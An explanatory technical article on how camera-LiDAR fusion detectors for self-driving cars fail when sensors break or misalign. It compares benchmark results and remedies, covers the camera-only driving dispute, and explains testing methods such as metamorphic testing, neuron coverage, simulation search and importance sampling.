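A network that combines cameras and LiDAR can stop detecting objects when the LiDAR fails, even though its cameras still work. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three such networks in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* With both sensors, the networks had an mAP of 67% to 69%. Without LiDAR, all three fell to 0.0%, while a detector that used only cameras scored 32.6% on the same scenes. Without cameras, they lost only about 10 points. A second sensor works as a backup only if the network can detect objects with either sensor alone and bad data from a failed sensor doesn't corrupt the data from the working one.

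### Combining the sensors in one map

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, describe how the widely used network BEVFusion combines its sensors:

1. One encoder turns the camera images into features, which are numbers that describe the content of each part of an image. Another encoder does the same for the LiDAR points.
2. The network projects both sets of features onto one bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. LiDAR points already have 3D positions, but for images the network has to estimate depth.
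3. In each grid cell, it places the camera features and the LiDAR features side by side.
4. Further layers, the BEV encoder, combine each cell with its neighbours, which also corrects small errors in placement. A detection head turns the result into boxes.

Training determines how heavily the BEV encoder relies on each sensor. As a simplified example, suppose that it calculates the evidence for a pedestrian in a cell as

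evidence = 0.8 × LiDAR signal + 0.2 × camera signal

and that the network reports a pedestrian if the result is above 0.5. When both signals are 1, the evidence is 1.0. If the cameras die it is still 0.8, and the network detects the pedestrian. If the LiDAR dies it is 0.2, and the network misses a pedestrian whom the cameras recorded clearly.

This over-reliance on one type of sensor data, or modality, is called modality dominance. LiDAR tends to dominate object detection because it measures positions directly. Ordinary training also includes no frames without LiDAR, so relying on it completely does not increase a network's training loss.

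The same weights let false LiDAR data through. If interference creates points in an empty cell, the LiDAR signal there may be 1 while the camera signal is 0. The evidence is then 0.8, and the network reports a pedestrian who does not exist. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of effect cross-modal contamination.

Some networks use LiDAR distances to place image features on the grid, so LiDAR can also affect the camera features before the two sets are combined. In one test, Zhang and colleagues switched off the LiDAR and compared two ways of placing the same image features. The network scored 0.0% when forced to keep using LiDAR-guided placement and 31.6% when forced to place the features without LiDAR distances.

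### Missing data and wrong data

*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a missing sensor from one that is "corrupted-but-present". If a LiDAR cable breaks, software can detect that no data are arriving and switch to the cameras. Essl and colleagues built such a switch into their network, SB-BEVFusion. It averages the camera and LiDAR features when both are available and, when one set is missing, passes on the other unchanged. But a LiDAR that picks up laser pulses from another car still delivers point clouds in the right format and at the right time, so it doesn't trigger the switch.

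A sensor that returns wrong data can hurt a detector more than one that returns no data. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a 2025 detector that sends each candidate object to a camera branch, a LiDAR branch or a joint one. Its mAP was 71.2% with intact sensors, 42.4% without LiDAR, and 10.8% under simulated crosstalk, which is interference between LiDARs. MoME's designers trained it to handle sensor failures, but apparently not crosstalk. BEVFusion handles crosstalk much better, with a published mAP of 67.3%, about a point below its clean score.

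In 3D panoptic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every point and separates individual objects. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift lowered leading methods' scores on this task by 5 to 16 percentage points, and that combining a corrupted sensor with a good one could give a worse result than the good one alone.

Many LiDAR faults remove only part of the data. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the LiDAR's field of view from 360 to 120 degrees, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to 20.2%. It kept 30% of its score, roughly the share of the surroundings that the LiDAR still covered. The cameras still covered the rest, but the network evidently made little use of them there. Reducing the LiDAR from 32 beams to four lowered mAP to 41.2%, so a few points in every direction were more useful to the network than a dense scan of one third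 of the surroundings.

### Misalignment and delay

Fusion can also fail when every sensor works. If a knock turns a camera by one degree and the software does not correct for it, an object 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. At three degrees the error is 2.6 metres. Late camera images also show objects in different positions from the LiDAR data. In either case, the BEV map may contain the same car twice.

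Essl and colleagues tested spatial misalignment and timing errors at three levels each. BEVFusion's clean NDS of 70% fell to 58%, 49% and 42% with spatial misalignment, and to 63%, 54% and 47% with timing errors. Without any cameras, it scored 54%. The network might therefore have done better without camera input at the two higher levels of spatial misalignment, provided that the simulation left the LiDAR's own positions correct. More robust designs hardly helped, as the best of the networks they compared scored 45% at the highest level of misalignment.

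### MSC-Bench

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested fusion networks with 16 types of corruption at three severities, using the nuScenes validation set. Ten of the types are single corruptions, and Camera Crash and Frame Lost have the same settings as in RoboBEV:

| Corruption | What happens | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Crash | The same cameras stay dead | 2, 4 or 5 of 6 cameras |
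| Frame Lost | Individual images go missing at random | Probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 |
| Cross Sensor | The LiDAR has fewer beams | 8, 16 or 20 beams removed |
| Crosstalk | Interference creates false LiDAR points | 3%, 7% or 12% of pulses |
| Incomplete Echo | Some laser readings are missing | Drop ratio of 75%, 85% or 95% |
| Spatial Misalignment | Camera and LiDAR data no longer line up | 1°, 2° or 3°, with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60% |
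| Temporal Misalignment | A sensor repeats an old frame | Probability of 20%, 40% or 60% |
| Motion Blur | Jitter disturbs images and points | Jitter of 0.06, 0.10 or 0.13 |
| Fog | Both sensors lose visibility | Visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres |
| Snow | Snowfall affects both sensors | 5, 35 or 70 mm per hour |

The other six types combine Camera Crash or Frame Lost with one of the three LiDAR faults. The next table shows the share of its clean NDS that each of six detectors kept, averaged over the severities:

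| Detector | Camera Crash | Cross Sensor | Crosstalk | Incomplete Echo | Camera Crash and Cross Sensor | Mean of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 48% | 67% |
| Is-Fusion | 69% | 47% | 72% | 63% | 38% | 62% |
| TransFusion | 72% | 40% | 57% | 54% | 38% | 60% |
| SparseFusion | 66% | 41% | 57% | 52% | 42% | 60% |
| DeepInteraction | 62% | 45% | 65% | 60% | 34% | 59% |
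| BEVFusion | 64% | 30% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 55% |

Losing LiDAR beams hurt detection more than losing most of the cameras, as modality dominance would predict. CMT, which was trained with one sensor missing in some frames, was the most robust of the six detectors. But it also used larger images and a different image backbone from the other five, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of its lead came from the training.

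Two faults together gave the lowest scores, but they do not seem to have made each other worse. CMT kept 72% of its score under Camera Crash and 65% under Cross Sensor. Multiplying these shares gives an expected 47% under both faults, and CMT kept 48%. The other detectors kept more than the same calculation gives for them.

Which sensor matters most depends on the task. Hao, Liu and colleagues also tested four networks that draw road maps. Cameras often matter more for this task because they record lane markings well. GeMap, one of the four, kept 89% of its mAP with fewer LiDAR beams but only 46% under Camera Crash. Snow was the worst single corruption for all four networks, leaving them with 20% to 24% of their clean scores.

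Some of the benchmark's numbers look doubtful. BEVFusion's score with a LiDAR fault changed by no more than a hundredth of a point when the testers added a camera fault, whichever one they chose. Camera Crash on its own lowered its score by more than a third, so an error in the test or the table is a more likely explanation than the network ignoring its cameras.

The results also conflict with those of other groups. BEVFusion kept 64% of its NDS in MSC-Bench with at most five cameras missing, but 88% in Zhang and colleagues' tests with all six missing. For CMT, the figures are 72% and 93%. Losing fewer cameras should not lower the score more, so the tests probably differ in how they represent a dead camera or in the exact versions of the networks. Results also differ between papers with the same first author. Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor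 HD Map Construction?* that the map network MapTR keeps 98% of its score under Cross Sensor, but the figure in MSC-Bench is 63%.

### Grace-BEV

Zhang and colleagues designed Grace-BEV as an addition to existing fusion detectors. It lets a detector use its cameras without LiDAR, and it works in three steps.

It first places the image features on the BEV grid twice. Path A uses LiDAR distances to position them, and path B uses only the images. A small network called the TrustGate Router then decides how to mix the results. For each channel of the LiDAR feature map, it takes the average and the maximum over the whole grid, and from these values it calculates a number α between 0 and 1:

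image features = α × path A + (1 − α) × path B

In the last step, a module called the FailSafe Fusion Block replaces BEVFusion's simple combination of camera and LiDAR features. It computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each value from both sets of features together, so it can reduce LiDAR features in one part of the map and keep them elsewhere. The weighted features then go to the detection head.

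The training also has three phases. First, Path B starts from an existing camera-only detector and trains for one pass through the data without LiDAR. The researchers then freeze the encoders and train only the router and the fusion block for three passes, using modality dropout, which removes a sensor's data at random. Half of the samples contain data from both sensors, a quarter from cameras only and a quarter from LiDAR only. Finally, the whole network trains for three more passes with the same proportions.

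The table shows the mAP of BEVFusion with and without the addition:

| Fault | BEVFusion | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Only 4 LiDAR beams | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| LiDAR view of 120° | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| Faulty laser reflections from objects | 34.3% | 59.9% |
| No LiDAR | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| No cameras | 56.2% | 63.6% |

With two other detectors, the score without LiDAR rose from zero to 34.2% for one and 34.7% for the other. The addition has 1.2 million parameters, compared with BEVFusion's 40.8 million, and increased processing time by only 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

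The recovery looks less impressive next to the camera-only detector that path B started from, which scored 32.6% by itself. Grace-BEV prevents the fusion step from losing the information from the cameras, but it does not make up for a failed LiDAR. A manufacturer could get the same benefit by running a separate camera-only detector, though that would require more computation.

Modality dropout was essential but not sufficient. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to BEVFusion without the new modules, the score without LiDAR rose only to 12.1%, while the score with both sensors working fell from 66.9% to 56.1% and the score without cameras also fell. With the modules in place, the score without LiDAR rose with the share of training samples that lacked LiDAR, from 5.2% with none to 22.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 25%. Skipping the initial camera training hurt even more, leaving the network at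 only 2.1% without LiDAR and 23.4% with both sensors working.

The router's contribution is less clear. Its average α fell from 0.81 with intact sensors to 0.49 without LiDAR, so path A still received about half the weight. In a separate test without LiDAR, fixing α at 0.5 gave a score of 24.1%, compared with 32.8% for the router. But the router computes α only from LiDAR features, and an empty point cloud should give the same features in every frame. α would then be 0.49 every time, and the two scores should be almost identical.

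Nor does a fallback help when both sensors degrade together. In the heaviest simulated snow, BEVFusion scored 0.5%, and Grace-BEV raised this to 2.5%.

### Other remedies

Several other detectors can work with one sensor. The table compares their mAP on nuScenes:

| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras only | LiDAR only | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 1.1% | 56.4% | Essl and colleagues |
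| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 20.0% | 64.5% | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 35.0% | 58.2% | Essl and colleagues |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CMT | 69.7% | 37.8% | 61.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEFormer | 70.5% | 41.0% | 62.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MoME | 71.2% | 42.4% | 63.2% | Thai and colleagues |

Robustness to a missing sensor does not have to reduce clean accuracy. SB-BEVFusion trains on every sample three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone. Its clean mAP is slightly higher than BEVFusion's, although its clean NDS is 0.6 points lower. CMT uses modality dropout in the same proportions as Grace-BEV and still has a high clean score. The 11-point loss that Zhang and colleagues found with dropout alone may therefore be due more to their network or training schedule than to dropout. CMT, MEFormer and MoME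 are more accurate than Grace-BEV without LiDAR, but they have about twice as many parameters.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports unusually good results without LiDAR. Its detector, trained with a dropout probability of 15%, keeps 67% of its clean mAP with cameras alone, compared with 60% for MoME. With LiDAR alone, it keeps 85%.

*ModalPatch* (2026) describes a module that handles short interruptions by predicting the missing sensor's features from earlier frames. It estimates how uncertain these predictions are when combining them with the other sensor's features. Added to existing detectors, the module raised mAP by an average of 4.7 points at a drop rate of 10% and by 11.1 points at 30%. It should help less with a sensor that doesn't recover, because the earlier frames soon become outdated.

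These figures don't cover sensors that send wrong data. Thai and colleagues address that case by adding small correction modules to a trained detector, whose parameters stay fixed. The modules change nothing at first, then learn to adjust damaged features so that the detector finds more objects. On KITTI-C, they raised one detector's AP for cars in snow from 35% to 55% without reducing its score on clean data. Added to MoME, they raised mAP under crosstalk from 10.8% to 16.3%, which is still far below MoME's score with no LiDAR. They also lowered its mAP on clean data by half a percentage point.

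Mohan's UP-Fuse instead estimates how uncertain the camera features are and gives unreliable ones less weight. Sensor failures lowered its panoptic segmentation score by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an earlier fusion method. According to *SARFusion* (2026), many existing methods prepare mainly for predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. Its detector estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene and chooses a camera, LiDAR or fused branch for each candidate object.

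Combining several measures can improve robustness more than any one of them alone. Hao, Zhao and colleagues added three to MapTR: modality dropout, random removal of image areas and laser points during training, and a new fusion module. Without them, MapTR kept an average of 69.5% of its clean score across 13 corruptions. Dropout alone raised this only to 70.0%, and the fusion module alone lowered it to 67.3%, but all three together raised it to 79.1%. Clean mAP also rose, from 62.5% to 71.5%.

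Cars could also use the sensors of nearby vehicles as a backup. But Du, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *RCP-Bench* that 14 kinds of camera corruption significantly reduced the performance of ten networks that share perception between vehicles.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's driving software relies on cameras alone. In 2021, the company announced that it would remove radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had long criticised LiDAR for its high cost. The cost matters because a national robotaxi business would need millions of vehicles, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains.

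Musk also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that combining cameras, radar and LiDAR was probably the right solution. Musk replied that LiDAR and radar cause "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Teslarati). He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. According to Electrek (2025), Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep them.

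Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo's fully autonomous cars were driving on a growing network of freeways, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026).

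Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) takes the opposing view, calling cameras incredible but insufficient for fully autonomous driving at scale. LiDAR adds precise 3D shape, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes that people can drive using only their eyes. But in a talk covered by TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he suggested that cameras alone would be enough only for a system meant to "approximately match" a human driver.

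The answer to Musk's question depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose the cameras and the LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses one pedestrian in a million, but it also brakes for false detections from either one. A car that brakes only when both detect someone makes fewer false stops but misses about two pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with one sensor. Extra sensors can therefore reduce safety if the designer chooses the wrong rule.

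The benefit of having several sensors also depends on whether they fail independently. If heavy snow blinds both the camera and the LiDAR in one of every 10,000 situations, the car will miss at least that share of pedestrians, however good the sensors are in clear weather. Darkness mainly affects the camera. In Zhang and colleagues' strongest simulation of night, the camera detector DETR3D scored 2%, while the LiDAR detector CenterPoint's score stayed at 56%.

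Darkness has also limited Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. In October 2026 the company extended its closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm, which is still an hour earlier than at its launch in 2025. Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets that were hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) argues that LiDAR would solve this because it supplies its own light. LiDAR would probably help, but a kitten reflects few laser pulses at a distance, and the older LiDAR detector PointPillars had trouble with bicycles for the same reason.

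The benchmarks support part of each side's case. MoME's collapse under crosstalk shows that a bad sensor can ruin a fusion network's output, as Musk fears. But removing the LiDAR would give up its benefit when it works. Grace-BEV scores 68% with both sensors and 33% with cameras alone, so a detector that can ignore a faulty LiDAR keeps most of the advantage of having one.

These scores cannot show how safely a car could drive with cameras alone. The camera detectors in these tests learned from less than six hours of nuScenes recordings, while a company with a large fleet can train on far more. Both mAP and NDS reward exact positions in metres, which favours LiDAR, and a planner may not need that precision for every object. The benchmarks also leave out radar, the sensor behind Musk's claim about Tesla's own experience. A direct test would compare the crash rates of the same driving system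 with and without the extra sensors. Waymo's 200 million miles do not provide this comparison, because its system used cameras, LiDAR and radar together.

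## How can testers find failures that nobody listed in advance?

Testers can find unlisted failures with a program that changes the inputs, checks each output against a general rule and steers the search towards inputs closer to failure. Such methods have exposed thousands of wrong outputs in driving networks that did well in ordinary tests. They are less useful for estimating how often the failures would occur on the road, and some reported failures come from an unrealistic image or a poorly chosen rule.

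A corruption benchmark covers only the faults its designers thought of, mostly one at a time. Dong and colleagues used 27 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 135 test conditions. Pairs of different corruptions would add 8,775 conditions and groups of three another 365,625, but none of these would include a fault missing from the original 27. A program can also generate new inputs, but nobody has labelled them, so testers need another way to tell whether the network's output is wrong. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

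### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, often none, and compares the network's outputs before and after the change. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

Suppose a detector finds three cars and a cyclist in a street image. The tester darkens the image slightly and runs the detector again. The street is the same, so the detector should find the same four objects. If the cyclist's box disappears, the tester knows without any annotation that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The tester can repeat this on 1,000 images and count the disagreements to get a failure rate for darkening. But if the detector misses a cyclist in both versions of an image, the outputs agree and the test doesn't catch the error.

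An early application to driving came from Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle. The researchers changed the images in nine ways, including brightness, blur, rain, fog and small rotations. Requiring exactly the same angle every time would have caused many false alarms, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. They therefore allowed some error:

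(human angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The human driver's steering angle comes from the original recording, so the changed image needs no new label.

The steering angles range from −25 to 25 degrees, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Chauffeur has an MSE of 0.06, so with λ = 5 the limit on the squared error is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. Suppose the human driver steered straight ahead. If the network outputs 0.6 (15 degrees) in simulated rain, the squared error is 0.36 and the output counts as a failure. An output of 0.5 (12.5 degrees) gives a squared error of 0.25 and passes, although a car steering that sharply would soon leave a straight road.

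With the tolerance λ set to 5, the method reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. Rambo in fog accounted for 4,112 of these errors. The counts depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut errors in fog from 9,018 to 2,801, and errors under simple changes such as blur and rotation from 23,391 to 3. The totals therefore show that failures exist, but they are a poor measure of how unsafe a network is.

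For the simple changes, the researchers counted only those that left the average error close to the original. This rule excluded large rotations, which change the correct steering angle. It would also exclude a blur that caused errors on almost every image.

Some relations require the output to change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests for vehicles that share sensor data. The system has to detect an object that the tester inserts and stop detecting one that the tester deletes. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into relations. Under one of these, the car should slow down if a red light appears at an intersection. Three experts agreed with 93% of the German relations and 94% of the Californian ones. One objection was that a car should not have to slow down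 at a new 50 km/h sign if it is already driving more slowly. AutoMT therefore checks the car's speed before it chooses a relation.

### Neuron coverage

A tester also has to decide which changes to try and when to stop. For ordinary software, engineers often use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore introduced a similar measure for neural networks:

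neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold. Coverage, the share of neurons activated, therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a six-neuron example in which the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

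Tian and colleagues used coverage to guide their search. Their program applied two randomly chosen changes to an image. If the result activated new neurons, the program kept the image and gave priority to the same changes in later attempts. After too many unsuccessful attempts, it moved on to another image. Starting from 100 images, the search raised the coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing network from 46% to 88%. One part of Rambo had already reached 97% coverage with the original 100 images, so there was little room for improvement.

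According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can achieve nearly full neuron coverage, but the network can still fail on other inputs. Activating each neuron once tests few of the combinations of activations that determine the output.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage helps find defects. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles, using a method that deliberately increased coverage. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The defects in this study were errors caused by adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes designed to mislead a network, so the results are weaker evidence about naturally occurring failures.

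Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images from four datasets and tested five networks. They grouped similar errors so that they would not count the same underlying fault many times. Coverage showed no correlation with the number of faults found, but a measure of how varied the images were did:

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

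Each row of V contains one image's features, taken from an existing image network, and det is the determinant. If two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), their diversity is 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.9, 0.1), almost the same as the first's, diversity falls to 0.01. A tester can calculate this without labeling the images or running the network under test.

A table in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many other coverage criteria proposed since 2017. A leading one, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this score can fall when the tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set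 tests everything the smaller one did.

Neural Coverage's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help a program generate tests.

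### Grouping errors by cause

A search may return thousands of failing images that have only a few causes. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a method called HUDD to sort them. For each failing image, HUDD works backwards from the network's output to produce a heatmap of how much each neuron contributed. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, so nobody has to name the possible causes beforehand. An engineer looks at each group to work out what its images have in common.

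HUDD helps testers find the causes of a network's errors by grouping them. One example is a network that monitors a driver's eyes. The simulator that produced its images spread head positions evenly between fully left and fully right, so few images showed either extreme, where one eye is barely visible. Average accuracy could hide failures on these images, but grouping the errors would reveal them. In tests on automotive networks, HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error, but it can only group failures that a labelled test set has already exposed.

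### Searching in simulation

A simulator provides the correct answer for every scene, because the program that draws a pedestrian knows where the pedestrian is. A typical search works as follows:

1. The tester describes a scenario by parameters such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the height of the sun, and sets a plausible range for each.
2. The simulator runs a first batch of random combinations.
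3. A program scores how close each run came to a failure, for example by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
4. It keeps the worst runs, changes or combines their parameters, and runs the new versions.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road when the car is 40, 30 or 20 metres away, and the smallest gaps between them in the three runs are 6, 2.5 and 4 metres respectively. A pass-or-fail test would treat the runs alike because none ends in a collision. The search instead concentrates on distances around 30 metres, where the gap was smallest. It may find a gap of 0.8 metres when the pedestrian steps out with the car 27 metres away, and a collision when the car is 26 metres away.

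In 2016, Abdessalem and colleagues used this kind of search to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians they can hardly see, according to Tian and colleagues. The search optimized several objectives at once, based on critical situations chosen by experts. A search that tests a detector could score each situation by the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, or by the number of frames in which the detector misses one.

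The score determines what the search finds. If it measures only the gap, the search may produce scenarios in which a pedestrian jumps out two metres in front of a fast car and no driver could avoid a collision. It may also keep finding slight variations of the same collision and never reach another kind. Testers can limit the parameters to help exclude unavoidable collisions, and add a bonus for unfamiliar scenarios to help the search find different ones.

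Testers can also search for violations of metamorphic relations, as in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025). One of its relations requires a car to slow down when day changes to night. Another requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when more road users appear. This rule can be reasonable only if the new road users are not in the way.

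Besides wrong boxes, generated tests can expose delays that a test of accuracy alone would miss. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) made fewer than 670 changes to a LiDAR point cloud so that a detector would report more objects and need more time. This increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. The missing frames led to significant errors in the predicted paths of other road users.

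### Importance sampling

A search can show that a failure exists, but because it deliberately favours bad cases, the share of runs that fail says nothing about risk. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester simulates rare cases more often than they occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ failureᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and failureᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. Scenario xᵢ has true probability p(xᵢ), and the tester sampled it with probability q(xᵢ).

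Suppose strong glare occurs in one drive out of 1,000, and the system fails in 20% of drives with glare and in no others. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. If the tester simulates 1,000 ordinary drives, there is an 82% chance of seeing no failure at all. Instead, the tester puts glare in half of the drives. About 100 of the 500 drives with glare then fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

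(100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0002

The typical error of this estimate is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need around 555,000 drives for the same precision.

The method depends on the assumed probabilities. If glare really occurs in one drive out of 100, the true failure probability is 0.002, ten times the estimate. The simulation would still produce about 100 failures, so testers could not detect the mistake from the results, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. For a fault such as a cracked lens, whose frequency nobody has measured, importance sampling can therefore estimate the risk only for an assumed frequency.

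A poor choice of q can make the estimate unreliable or too low. In the example, each drive without glare has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. If one of those 500 drives failed, it would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it eleven times as high. The tester would need many more drives without glare to know whether that failure was a fluke. If q is zero for a situation that does occur, such as glare on a wet road, the estimate leaves out every failure in that situation.

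### Perturbed images and failed drives

Most of the image tests above measure a network's output without letting it drive. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, measured failures in both the output and the driving. They collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier research and kept 32, after removing those that made the road unrecognisable or the picture unrealistic. They set five intensities for each by eye, with the strongest still leaving the scene understandable to them.

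The experiments tested two networks. SegFormer assigned a class to every pixel in computer-generated street scenes. Its score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. DAVE-2 used camera images to steer a simulated car and control its speed. In each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, it drove ten roads at each of the five intensities, or 50 runs per perturbation. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

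| Perturbation | SegFormer's average IoU | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing (parts of the image blended together) | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
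| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Shifted image | Not tested | 20% | 64% |

Every perturbation except zigzag lines caused at least one failed drive. The damage a perturbation did to SegFormer's output poorly predicted whether it would make DAVE-2 fail. Impulse noise was among the worst for SegFormer but almost harmless to DAVE-2, while snow barely affected SegFormer but made most drives in the Udacity simulator fail. Across all perturbations with scores for both tasks, the correlation between average IoU and driving success, calculated from the published averages, is close to zero (0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car).

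This is only an indirect test of whether perception errors predict driving failures, because DAVE-2 does not use SegFormer's output and the two networks saw different images. The study does show that testers cannot use one network's sensitivity to a perturbation to predict another's. Even between the two simulators, success rates were only weakly correlated (0.30). Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because the simulated cars move differently, though they also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator.

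The type of failure matters too. All 35 failed drives with snow in Udacity ended with the car leaving its lane, while all 27 failed drives with increased saturation in Donkey Car were timeouts, which would often be less dangerous.

### Perception error models

A perception error model (PEM) makes the link between detection errors and driving easier to study. It leaves out the sensor images and the detector. The simulator already knows the true positions of all objects, and the PEM adds the kinds of mistake that a real detector would make:

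true scene → PEM → scene with errors → planner → driving response

The program can simulate many more drives because it does not have to draw realistic images or run a large network. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to the open-source driving software Apollo, using nuScenes recordings. The errors in their model depend on where an object is and how much of it other objects hide. They also depend on earlier errors, since a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next.

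This last dependence can change the result greatly. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person for a full second, or ten frames in a row, is 0.1¹⁰, which is one in ten billion. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%. The average miss rate is 10% in both cases, but a planner that can handle only isolated misses would be safe only if the misses are independent.

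Testers can combine a PEM with the methods above. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2023) used importance sampling with PEMs to estimate the probability of rare collisions during emergency braking. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that hardly lower a detector's score but make the planner fail. They found such errors systematically in the CARLA simulator. This is direct evidence that a good perception score does not guarantee safe driving.

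A perception error model (PEM) can reproduce only the errors in the data it was fitted to. If that data came from intact cameras, the model will include no errors caused by a cracked lens unless the tester adds them. A PEM is useful for finding out which mistakes are dangerous, but testers need a different test to find out which images cause them.

### Scenes from ontologies and world models

To test the detector itself, developers need new sensor data. They can generate it by simulating scenarios built with an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. The ontology by Bogdoll and colleagues has 100 classes, covering road users, actions, triggers, weather and corner case levels. A designer writes a short script, for example for a person who steps out from behind a trailer. Software turns the script into a scenario description and then into a file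 that the CARLA simulator can run. Extra scripts can add dead pixels or overexposure to the simulated camera images.

Because every scene has a readable description, developers can recombine its parts and know exactly what they have tested. But a person still has to add each object and action to the ontology, so this approach helps testers find unexpected combinations more than unexpected objects or actions. The simulator also limits how realistic the images look.

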